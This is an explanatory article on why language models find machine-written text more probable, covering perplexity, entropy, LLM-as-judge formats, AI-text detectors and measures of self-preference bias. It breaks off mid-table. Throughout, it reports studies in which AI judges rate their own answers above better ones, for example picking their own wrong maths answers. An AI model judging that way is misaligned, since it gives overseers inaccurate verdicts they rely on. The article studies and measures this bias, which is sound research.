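# Why language models find machine-written text more probable and more credible, and whether perplexity explains how they recognise their own

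## What does it mean for a model to find a text likely, credible or its own?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text and writes by choosing among those words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People also use language models to grade other models' answers, rank documents for a search engine, or check whether a claim is true. In these jobs, the models often favour machine-written text. A model that grades answers tends to rate its own above other text, which researchers call self-preference. Similarly, search systems tend to rank machine-written documents above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias.

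One explanation is that a model favours text it can easily predict, including its own. This is called the "perplexity account", after perplexity, the usual measure of predictability. Testing it takes a little arithmetic and some care with words like "prefer", "believe" and "recognise", which come from human psychology but are shorthand here for things an experimenter can measure.

### How a model writes

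In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a simplified example in which only four words can follow "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. It draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word from the longer text. Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and one German title in the book has 12 words but 27 tokens.

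Text is on-policy if the model generated it in the given context, and off-policy otherwise. An experimenter can also insert words at the start of a model's reply as if the model had written them. These words are called a prefill, and nothing in the token sequence shows that the model didn't write them.

The probabilities come from raw scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The program divides each score by a setting called temperature, raises the number *e* to the power of each result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The table gives the probabilities that Jurafsky and Martin work out for their four words. Its last column adds the entropy of each row, which measures how spread out the probabilities are and is explained in the next part.

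| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.38 |

At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Plain sampling at temperature 1 produces some strange sentences, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many of them that the program picks one fairly often. Most systems use a setting between the two.

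In pretraining, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the network so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually came next, which produces a base model. They then train the base model on instructions with suitable responses, and on pairs of replies in which someone, usually a person, has marked one as better. This produces a post-trained model, the kind that acts as an assistant and that people normally use as a judge.

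### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, −ln *p*. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of zero, and less probable tokens have higher surprise. The unit is the nat for the natural logarithm and the bit for base 2, as Pecina and Helcl (2025) explain in their lecture slides, *Statistical Methods in Natural Language Processing*.

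Entropy is the average surprise expected before the next token is seen, calculated by multiplying each possible token's surprise by its probability and adding the products. With four possible tokens, the maximum entropy is ln 4, about 1.39 nats, which occurs when all four are equally likely. Entropy can be low and surprise high at the same position in a text, because a model can give one token nearly all the probability when the text continues with another.

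Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. Take the sentence "She fed the cat" and suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives its four tokens these probabilities in turn:

- "She": 0.125, a surprise of 2.08 nats
- "fed": 0.25, a surprise of 1.39
- "the": 0.5, a surprise of 0.69
- "cat": 0.25, a surprise of 1.39

The surprises add up to 5.55 and average 1.39, and the exponential of that average is 4. So on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is also 4.

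Changing the last word to "printer", with a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity to about 15.9, though the other three words are the same and the sentence is still good English. If an earlier sentence had mentioned an empty paper tray, "printer" might have had a probability of 0.6, and with the other three probabilities unchanged the perplexity would be 3.2. A text's perplexity therefore depends on its context and on the model used to measure it. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. It is safer to compare two texts under one model.

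### How a judge gives its verdict

A judge is a language model used to score or compare texts. The use of models as judges spread quickly after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Language models commonly judge answers in one of three formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This brings out small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. In the second format, the judge scores a single answer, say from 1 to 5. This takes fewer judgements, but the scores are less stable when the judge model changes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and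 Martins, 2026) studies a newer format, in which the judge answers yes or no to each of a list of criteria. A short program can check some criteria, such as "no commas", so the experimenters know when the judge is wrong about them.

A judge model's verdict is a predicted token, so researchers can use the probabilities of the possible verdicts as well as the verdict it gives. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at the point where the judge gives its choice, and score answer A as p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). For numeric ratings, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, multiply each possible rating by its probability and add up the results, because the ratings alone clustered, often at 3, and produced many ties. GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable at the time, so they estimated them from 20 verdicts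 sampled at temperature 1.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were very similar, and then showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. These are old models and the test was deliberately hard, but swapping the order is still standard practice.

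Suppose a judge sees its own answer as A and a rival's as B, and gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20. Its own answer scores 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. When the order is swapped, its own answer is B, and the judge gives "B" 0.36 and "A" 0.44, for a score of 0.45. The average over both orders is 0.60, a mild preference for its own text. Zheng and colleagues adopted a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if it wins in both orders, so this pair would be a tie. Two studies of the same judge can therefore disagree about whether it prefers its own text because they use different scoring rules.

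### Probable, good, believed and recognised

People often say "the model likes this text" to mean one of four different things. The model may assign the text high probability, rate it as good, judge its claims to be true, or identify it as its own.

Perplexity measures how likely a model finds a text, and a rating measures how credible the model finds it. In an older family of automatic metrics, the rating was itself a measure of probability. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 evaluators of this kind, including BARTScore and GPTScore, which score a summary by the log probability that the underlying model gives it. The evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own underlying model, especially when they had no human-written summary to compare with. This bias is a problem for anyone who uses such a metric, but it comes close to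 restating that a model gives its own summaries high probability. When a model is instead asked to judge a text's quality, its rating is not defined by probability, so experiments are needed to find out whether probability affects it.

Belief is the hardest to define. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model learns to produce predictable and coherent text, and that the basic training methods have no way to enforce truth, so a popular misconception can be a very probable sentence. One way to test belief is to ask the model the question that the text answers, with and without the text, and see whether the text moves the model's answer towards its own. Asking the model to rate the text is a poor substitute. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. They describe an elementary problem that it could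 solve when asked separately but misjudged after reading the answers. The wrong answers may have swayed it, or it may have graded them without working out the problems. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, which suggests that many of them came from not working out the problems.

Self-recognition means telling one's own text from other text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, test it explicitly by asking a model which of two summaries it wrote, or whether it wrote a given one. They use "self" in what they call a "prosaic" sense, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself. *Know Thyself?* (2025) adds a harder task, picking the author from a list of ten models, where random guessing is right one time in ten. Some models answer "yes" to almost everything, so yes/no tests must measure how much more often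 a model answers "yes" for its own text than for other text. Recognition can also be implicit, when a model processes its own text differently without reporting it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measures this by the entropy of the model's predictions, which is lower on text the model generated than on text by other models.

A model can find a text likely without taking it for its own. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, whether it had written various short texts. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88. For famous passages such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, the probability was near zero, although the model had memorised them and had very low entropy on them. This rules out the idea that a model claims whatever text it finds predictable. Predictability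 could still matter for less famous text, since the model may have rejected the famous passages because it knew who wrote them.

Tests of self-recognition can also confuse authorship with quality. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to pick out their own answer picked the one they seemed to consider best, whoever had written it. Scores from such a test would reflect judgements of quality, even if they looked like recognition. Labels that attribute a text to the judge or to someone else also bias the verdict, in both directions, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). This effect is not evidence that the judge noticed anything in the text itself.

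### The perplexity account and its rival

The first reports date from 2023. In *G-Eval*, GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 higher than human-written ones even where people preferred the human ones, and the paper suggested that a model might apply the same idea of quality when it writes and when it grades. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias. Two explanations followed in 2024. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it, while Wataoka and colleagues proposed that they favour it because it has low perplexity. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the second idea as judges "equating textual quality with per-token likelihood".

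Self-preference is not necessarily an error under either explanation, since a strong model's answer may be better. It is harmful when the judge prefers its own text even though that text is worse.

The perplexity account is a chain of two links:

1. A model's own text has lower perplexity for that model than comparable text by others.
2. Lower perplexity raises the rating the model gives, at equal quality.

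If a judge model prefers its own text only because that text has low perplexity, it should favour another author's text just as much when the two are equally predictable. The preference should remain at equal perplexity if it comes from the model recognising its own writing.

Even if both links hold on average, a judge may not prefer its own text. If own authorship correlates with low perplexity at 0.5, and low perplexity correlates with high ratings at 0.5, the correlation between own authorship and high ratings can still be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A judge might reward predictable text in general but rate its own text lower for some other fault, such as padding. Studies that measure only one link therefore provide little evidence about self-preference.

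Either link can also fail while the other holds. For every judge whose perplexities Wataoka and colleagues could compute, its own answers were more predictable on average, but one judge, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, showed no clear tendency to favour predictable answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used 8,192 news articles with human-written summaries and tried to identify each model's own summaries by their perplexity, which was expected to be lower. For Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model, the human summaries tended to be more predictable than its own.

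## Is a model's own text always more probable to it?

The Ministral result is mathematically possible, even though a model writes by drawing tokens that it considers probable. Whether the first link of the perplexity account holds depends on how varied each author's writing is, on the sampling temperature, and on how much of the original context the perplexity measurement includes.

### Average surprise on own and other text

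Treat each author as a set of probabilities for the next token. Let p be the model that measures the surprise, and q some other author, human or machine. When p writes at temperature 1, it draws each token exactly as often as its own probabilities imply, so its average surprise on its own text is its entropy, H(p). Its average surprise on q's text is the cross-entropy, which weights each token's surprise under p by how often q uses that token. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

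average surprise of p on q's text = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first part is q's entropy. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra surprise from predicting q's text with p's probabilities instead of q's. It is the average of ln(q/p) across tokens, weighted by q's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q assign the same probabilities.

A model p finds its own text more probable, on average, than text from a source q only if H(p) < H(q) + KL(q‖p). The KL term favours p's own text whenever q differs from p, but q's text can still be more probable to p if H(q) is low enough.

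Suppose a model p gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their surprises under p are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 nats, and p's average on its own text is 1.03. Another author, q, uses the same tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. On q's text, p's average surprise is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 1.61, or 0.76 nats. Of this, 0.39 is q's entropy and 0.37 is the KL divergence. q's text is more predictable under p than p's own text because q uses p's most probable token 90% of the time, while p uses it only half the time.

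| Text written by | Average surprise under p (nats) | Average surprise under q (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| q | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Two models can't both assign higher probability, on average, to the other's text than to their own. If q has lower entropy than p, its average surprise on p's text is H(p) plus a term that can't be negative, so it exceeds H(q), its average surprise on its own text. The less varied of two models therefore always assigns higher probability, on average, to its own text, at least when the texts are of equal length and written from the same prompt. The first link, that a model's own text is more probable to it, is in doubt only for a judge whose writing is more varied than its rival's.

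This happens in real base models. Cao, Valiant and Liang measured both sides of the inequality in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), with human writers as q. They gave base models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The models came from four families and had up to 72 billion parameters. Average surprise was much higher on the models' own continuations than on the human ones, and the gap grew as the text got longer.

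The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. A model is trained to continue human text, but when it writes, it continues its own. Eventually it draws a rare token, its predictions after that token are more spread out, and it then draws rare tokens more often. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already shown this drift in GPT-2. Larger models drift almost as much in prose, though somewhat less in code. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at the rate typical of prose, cutting the gap to a tenth of its size would take ten billion times as much data.

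### Comparing two models on one text

On average, an author's own probabilities always predict its text at least as well as any others, because the KL divergence can't be negative. In the rows of the table, the text by p has an average surprise of 1.03 under p and 1.55 under q, and the text by q has 0.39 under q and 0.76 under p. This result compares two models on one text, so it is different from the first link, which compares two texts under one model.

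The likelihood ratio, a text's probability under p divided by its probability under q, is therefore a better measure for guessing who wrote the text. A ratio above 1 points to p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test misses fewer cases at the same rate of false alarms. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) applies this to language models and finds that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens, at a rate equal to the KL divergence. The better a model predicts human text, the harder its own text is to tell from human text.

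A single token is weak evidence of authorship. If p writes one token, half the time it is the first one, which is more probable under q, so the ratio favours the wrong author. After 20 tokens drawn independently, the ratio is wrong only about 2% of the time. By contrast, someone who has one text by each author and picks the one with lower raw perplexity under p as p's own will tend to pick q's. Longer texts make that mistake more likely, because the average surprisal per token under p settles at 1.03 for p's text and 0.76 for q's.

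In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) prove error bounds for two tests of authorship. The bounds allow each token to depend on all the tokens before it. The first test attributes a text to whichever candidate model gives it the lowest perplexity, and requires only that the candidates' predictions differ by some minimum KL divergence. The second tests whether a text came from one known model when the alternative could be any other model or a person. It compares the text's average surprise under the known model with the entropy of that model's predictions along the same text, and attributes the text to the model only if the two are close.

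In the example, this second test would correctly reject q's text as too predictable, because its average surprise under p is only 0.76 nats, while p's entropy is 1.03. But text from an author who used the three tokens with probabilities of 0.63, 0 and 0.37 would also average 1.03 under p, so the test must also assume that no such author is among the suspects. Its errors fall exponentially with text length, but halving the tolerance while keeping the same rate of missed cases takes about four times as much text.

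Real models behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), the surprise of texts by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, measured under the model that wrote them, stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value. When Llama 3.1 8B was used to score a long text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, the surprise was several standard deviations above the expected value. If a model did recognise its own text from probabilities alone, comparing actual with expected surprise would work better than looking for low perplexity.

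### Why assistants usually find their own text predictable

Most systems don't write at temperature 1, and this helps the first link. If p writes at temperature 0.5 and we still measure surprise with its original probabilities, it draws the three tokens with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and its average surprise falls from 1.03 to 0.91 nats. At temperature 0, it always takes the first token, and the surprise is 0.69. Below a temperature of about 0.24, p's own text is more probable to it than q's text, which has an average surprise of 0.76. Raising the temperature to 2 increases p's surprise at its own text to 1.10.

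Temperature 0 picks the least surprising token at each step, but the resulting text isn't always the most probable overall, because a rarer word early on can lead to a more predictable continuation. Top-p sampling also lowers surprise by excluding the rarest tokens. It draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, often 90%.

Post-training has a similar effect, but it changes the probabilities themselves. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a model trained to earn a reward while staying close to its starting point. The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that starting point. If the first token earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 0.5, the probabilities in p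 become 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05.

The new model's entropy is 0.45 nats, down from 1.03, so its own text is much more predictable to it. Its average surprise on text by the original p is 1.46 nats. Post-training can thus widen the gap by making the model's own text less surprising to it and other text more surprising. The new probabilities are also close to those of q, so the counterexample roughly describes a base model reading text by its own post-trained version. Training on a reward doesn't always concentrate predictions, though, since a mild reward for a token that the model seldom uses would even them out.

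Cao and colleagues found both effects in practice. Lowering the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced the models' entropy and raised their surprise on human text. Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, did the same. In the largest tuned models, the entropy had fallen below the surprise on human text, so the first link held for them.

Human text should be less probable to a model, because human writers don't sample from a sharpened distribution and they know things that the model can't infer from the preceding words. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) also suggest in *Luminol-AIDetect* that people vary their transitions more because they have something to communicate, while models smooth out such variation. Measurements mostly support this expectation. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) scores each model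 on text it generated itself. A model's free writing often had the lowest perplexity, human text generally had higher perplexity, and human text that the model had edited fell in between.

Text written by one model can also have lower perplexity under another. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score personal narratives before and after newer models rewrote them. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8. Rewriting by GPT-5.4 lowered it to 17.7, by Claude Sonnet to 20.7 and by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.8.

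*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used GPT-2 and related models to measure the perplexity of human answers and of answers of similar length by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. The machine answers were usually more predictable, with an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the order tends to be reversed. If judges favour their own text because it has low perplexity, they should favour other models' text too.

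Baidya and colleagues call this direction a "polarity inversion". *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an early method that did the reverse, treating high entropy as a sign of machine writing. That would make sense for base models sampled freely, whose text was less predictable than human text.

### Prompt, length and subject matter

The derivation assumes that the model has the same context when it writes and when it measures surprise, which is often not the case. *LLM Self-Recognition* shows how much this matters by running its perplexity test twice, first with the original prompt in view, including the news article, and then with the summary alone. The models had written their summaries at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Human summaries averaged 25.7 tokens.

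| Model | AUROC with prompt (%) | AUROC without prompt (%) | Average length of its summaries (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.71 | 32.33 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.19 | 47.86 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.43 | 47.49 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.07 | 52.27 | 27.1 |

With the prompt, the first link held in almost every case. Without it, the Llama models' own summaries were more predictable only about as often as chance, and for Ministral the human summary was more predictable in about 68% of pairs. A model assigns different probabilities to a summary when it hasn't been given the article. Names and figures that the article made easy to predict become harder to predict, whoever wrote the summary. In the derivation, the author and the reader are therefore two different sets of probabilities, even though both come from the same network.

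This explains why the advantage disappears, but not why it reverses for Ministral. *LLM Self-Recognition* suggests that Ministral's training data may have overlapped with the BBC texts, which would make the human summaries familiar. The length of Ministral's summaries could also matter, but the direction of the effect is unclear, since later tokens have more context but longer summaries may contain more details. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations worked almost as well without the prompt, so the missing information was still somewhere in the text.

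A judge's input usually includes the question as well as the answers, so the figures computed with the prompt are closer to its situation. They don't match it exactly, because the model wrote its answer in reply to a question but, as a judge, gets that answer inside a grading prompt.

Length also affects perplexity, because the first tokens of a text have little context to make them predictable. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a new word raised perplexity most in short sentences. Among the paper's examples, a well-formed continuation that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest perplexity, while a continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest. The effect of length could also outweigh that of post-training. Instruction-tuned models produced text with higher perplexity under a separate model, OLMo2-13B, because they wrote shorter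 texts with a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. A difference in perplexity between a short answer and a long one can therefore reflect length as much as authorship.

Some kinds of human writing are as predictable as machine text. Patent claims, the statements that define what a patent protects, must be clear and concise, and lawyers write them in a set style. In *The Perplexity Trap*, Banerjee (2026) ran three probability-based detectors on 500 European telecom patents and 500 machine-written counterparts. On the claims, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% to 81% of the human texts as machine-written. Results were similar for patents in other fields and with larger scoring models.

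The model that wrote the text matters at least as much. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Falcon-7B, an older base model, to score human and machine texts without their prompts. The AUROC for plain probability was 76% on one benchmark, 56% on another and 43% on a third, called GEN. Within GEN, it was 78% for text by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B but 3% for text by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which means Falcon-7B gave the human text a higher probability in about 97% of pairs. It is no longer safe to assume that machine text is more predictable than human text, at least to a model that didn't write it.

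On the benchmark with the 76% result, Tang and colleagues also scored human drafts edited by AI, and AI drafts that a model, a tool or a person had reworked to sound human. Plain probability was a partial guide to who had done the final wording (AUROC 74%), but little better than chance for identifying who had written the draft (52%).

### How detectors use probability

Raw perplexity depends on both the author's habits and the difficulty of the subject. This is a problem both for detectors of machine text and for a model trying to recognise its own writing, so most detectors compare a text's probability with a baseline.

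DetectGPT, from 2023, measures how far a text's probability drops when a second model replaces some of its words while roughly keeping the meaning. The idea is that machine text sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, while changes to human text can make it more or less probable. The altered versions share the original's subject, so much of the subject's effect on probability cancels out. But the method needs many altered versions of every text.

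Fast-DetectGPT avoids most of that work by comparing each token's probability with the average expected from the model's own predictions. This is close to the second test of Radvand and colleagues. Binoculars uses two related models and divides the text's perplexity under one by a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual prompt or topic tends to raise both numbers, so their ratio can stay low even when the perplexity is high.

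Other detectors from 2026 alter the text or the scoring model and measure how the probabilities change. La Cava and Tagarelli shuffle the sentences and compare the perplexity before and after. After shuffling, perplexity varies more across machine texts than across human ones. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text using Temperature Sensitivity* (2026) changes the scoring model's temperature and finds that the probabilities change more on machine text.

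Tang and colleagues' method leaves the text unchanged and varies how much of it the model is given. Falcon-7B scores every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the token just before it. The difference is the gain in log probability from the earlier context. The detector subtracts the gain expected under the model's own predictions, which is another KL divergence, and adds up the results. Across the three benchmarks, it averaged an AUROC of 95%, against 78% for the temperature method, which came second, and 58% for plain probability. So the text carried a strong signal of machine authorship even where it was less probable than human text.

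Text length still affects these detectors. With false alarms limited to 5%, the method caught 40% of machine texts from their first 64 tokens and 80% from their first 256. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) found that the best threshold for a different detector shifted with text length, so a threshold chosen on short texts may not suit long ones.

*Telescope*, a method Nassif and Cooper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a different probability. It gives the model each token and then measures the probability that the same token comes next. After "She fed the cat", for instance, it takes the probability of a second "cat". It averages the surprisal of these repetitions, which is higher when they are less probable, and flags the text as machine-written if the average is high.

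Nassif and Cooper think that language models pick up a simple habit about repetition early in training and never lose it, and that the writing and scoring models both have it. As evidence, they show that the score rose sharply across the early training checkpoints of one model, Pythia-2.8B, and then levelled off. The signal is also mostly local. When the scoring model could see only one token of context, the score's AUROC on a set of ChatGPT answers fell from 0.995 to 0.897, while ordinary perplexity's fell from 0.991 to 0.761.

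In averages over 12 scoring models, Telescope had its clearest advantage over perplexity on rewritten text by non-native English speakers, with an AUROC above 0.999 against 0.825. Perplexity did better on 7 of the 15 datasets, including news stories by ChatGPT, where it scored 0.988 and Telescope 0.905. The machine-written text in these tests came from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which are older than the GPT-OSS models.

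## How much do judges favour their own text once quality is accounted for?

How often a judge prefers its own answers doesn't show how biased it is, because those answers may really be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but at least part of that preference may reflect quality, since the eight judges together gave its answers an average rank of 1.89, far ahead of any other model's. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of the competing answers, but it still favoured its own, placing them 0.73 ranks higher than the other judges did.

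Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same problem when comparing four families of open-weight models. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures preference for other models in the judge's family. A common score subtracts the support a judge gives other families from the support it gives its own. By that score, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge didn't favour its family at all. But the scores closely followed the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

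For each family's answers, Awuni and colleagues then compared the support from that family's own judge with the support from the other three. All four judges favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define a judge's bias as

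bias = SP − Acc

SP is the average probability with which the judge votes for its own answer, and Acc is the share of comparisons in which its own answer really is better. The same quantity splits into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × H − Acc × (1 − L)

H is the judge's average vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is the average when it is better. A high H means the judge gave its own answers credit they didn't deserve, and a low L means it didn't give them credit they deserved.

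Suppose a judge's own answers are better in 80% of comparisons, and it votes for them with an average probability of 0.9 when they are better and 0.6 when they are worse. Its win rate is 0.84, but its bias is only 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.04. A study of this judge could report a win rate of 84%, a 60% rate of voting for its own worse answers, or a bias of 4 percentage points.

To separate self-preference from real differences in quality, researchers need to know which answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers: 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to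 GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers counted a judge's choice of its own answer as legitimate if only that answer was correct, and as harmful if only the other one was.

Better models preferred their own answers more, mostly for good reason. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55% of all maths comparisons, against 8% for Llama-3.2-3B. When only one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was right 97% of the time in maths, 84% in knowledge and 85% in code. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for code.

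However, when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it picked its own answer in 86% of maths cases and 73% of knowledge cases. Stronger models generally showed more of this harmful self-preference, though the trend was weaker for code. The 86% figure is probably based on few problems. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and the rate was 100% against five of them, including small models that seldom solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong. Against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the rate was 53% and 50%.

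Judges made fewer of these errors when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The table shows the average harmful rate across the five judges that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this way. In the last column, a model that learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 replaces each judge and evaluates its own answers.

| Task | Verdict only (%) | Short reasoning first (%) | Long-reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
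| Maths | 50 | 29 | 22 |
| Knowledge | 66 | 54 | 49 |
| Code | 52 | 32 | 11 |

The first two columns use the same judges and the same answers, so the drop between them suggests that many harmful verdicts came from judges not checking the answers, as in the maths test by Zheng and colleagues. The last column is harder to compare with them, because the reasoning models are different judges and fail on different problems.

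### Subtracting a reference judgment

Because open-ended tasks have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a stand-in for true quality. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the reference models give those answers. The study tested judges on AlpacaEval instructions, TruthfulQA questions and German–English translation. In a check on 100 instructions, human annotators gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a win rate of 63% over a smaller model from the same family, and the reference models gave it 66%. The annotators and reference models agreed on 74% of the individual cases.

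Subtracting the reference models' win rate can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the reference models gave it 54.5%. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which means it slightly underrated itself. Comparing its 52.3% only with the 50.0% that Llama gave it would suggest a slight self-preference.

Small models had much higher DBG scores than larger ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Long reasoning didn't reliably lower the score. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.8, and the ordinary assistant version scored 2.6.

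The DBG score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. *Beyond the Surface* models the probability that a judge prefers its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap, b is the bias, and σ is the logistic function. The score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). With a bias of 0.5, this difference is 12 percentage points if the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only 2 if the judge's answer is much better (δ = 3). A strong judge can therefore get a low score partly because its opponent is weak.

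*Play Favorites* (2025) also compares the scores judges give their own answers with those from an independent judge, using a regression that allows for some judges being stricter than others. It reports bias in favour of a judge's own answers and those of models from the same family.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong models were more biased when they were wrong, while *Beyond the Surface* found that large models were less biased overall. Both can be true under the formula for bias. A strong model may have a high H, but its 1 − Acc is small because it is seldom worse than its opponent.

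### Swapping one wrong answer for another

Both measures also make weak judges look biased. Suppose a judge's answers are better in only 10% of comparisons and it votes at random. Its harmful rate is 50%, and its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 40 points, although it has no preference for itself. The DBG score of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct is close to that.

Roytburg and colleagues designed a test that removes this flaw. They take the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. For each one, they find another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and have the judge compare that answer with the reference. If the judge just can't tell which answer is right, it should vote for both wrong answers about equally often. For each question x, they calculate

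Δ(x) = s(own, reference) − s(other, reference)

where s is the probability of a vote for the first-named answer, averaged over both orders. If several models gave a wrong answer, they average the votes for those answers. The mean of Δ is the extra support that the judge gives its own wrong answers, and a paired t-test checks whether it is larger than chance would explain.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

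| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Δ |
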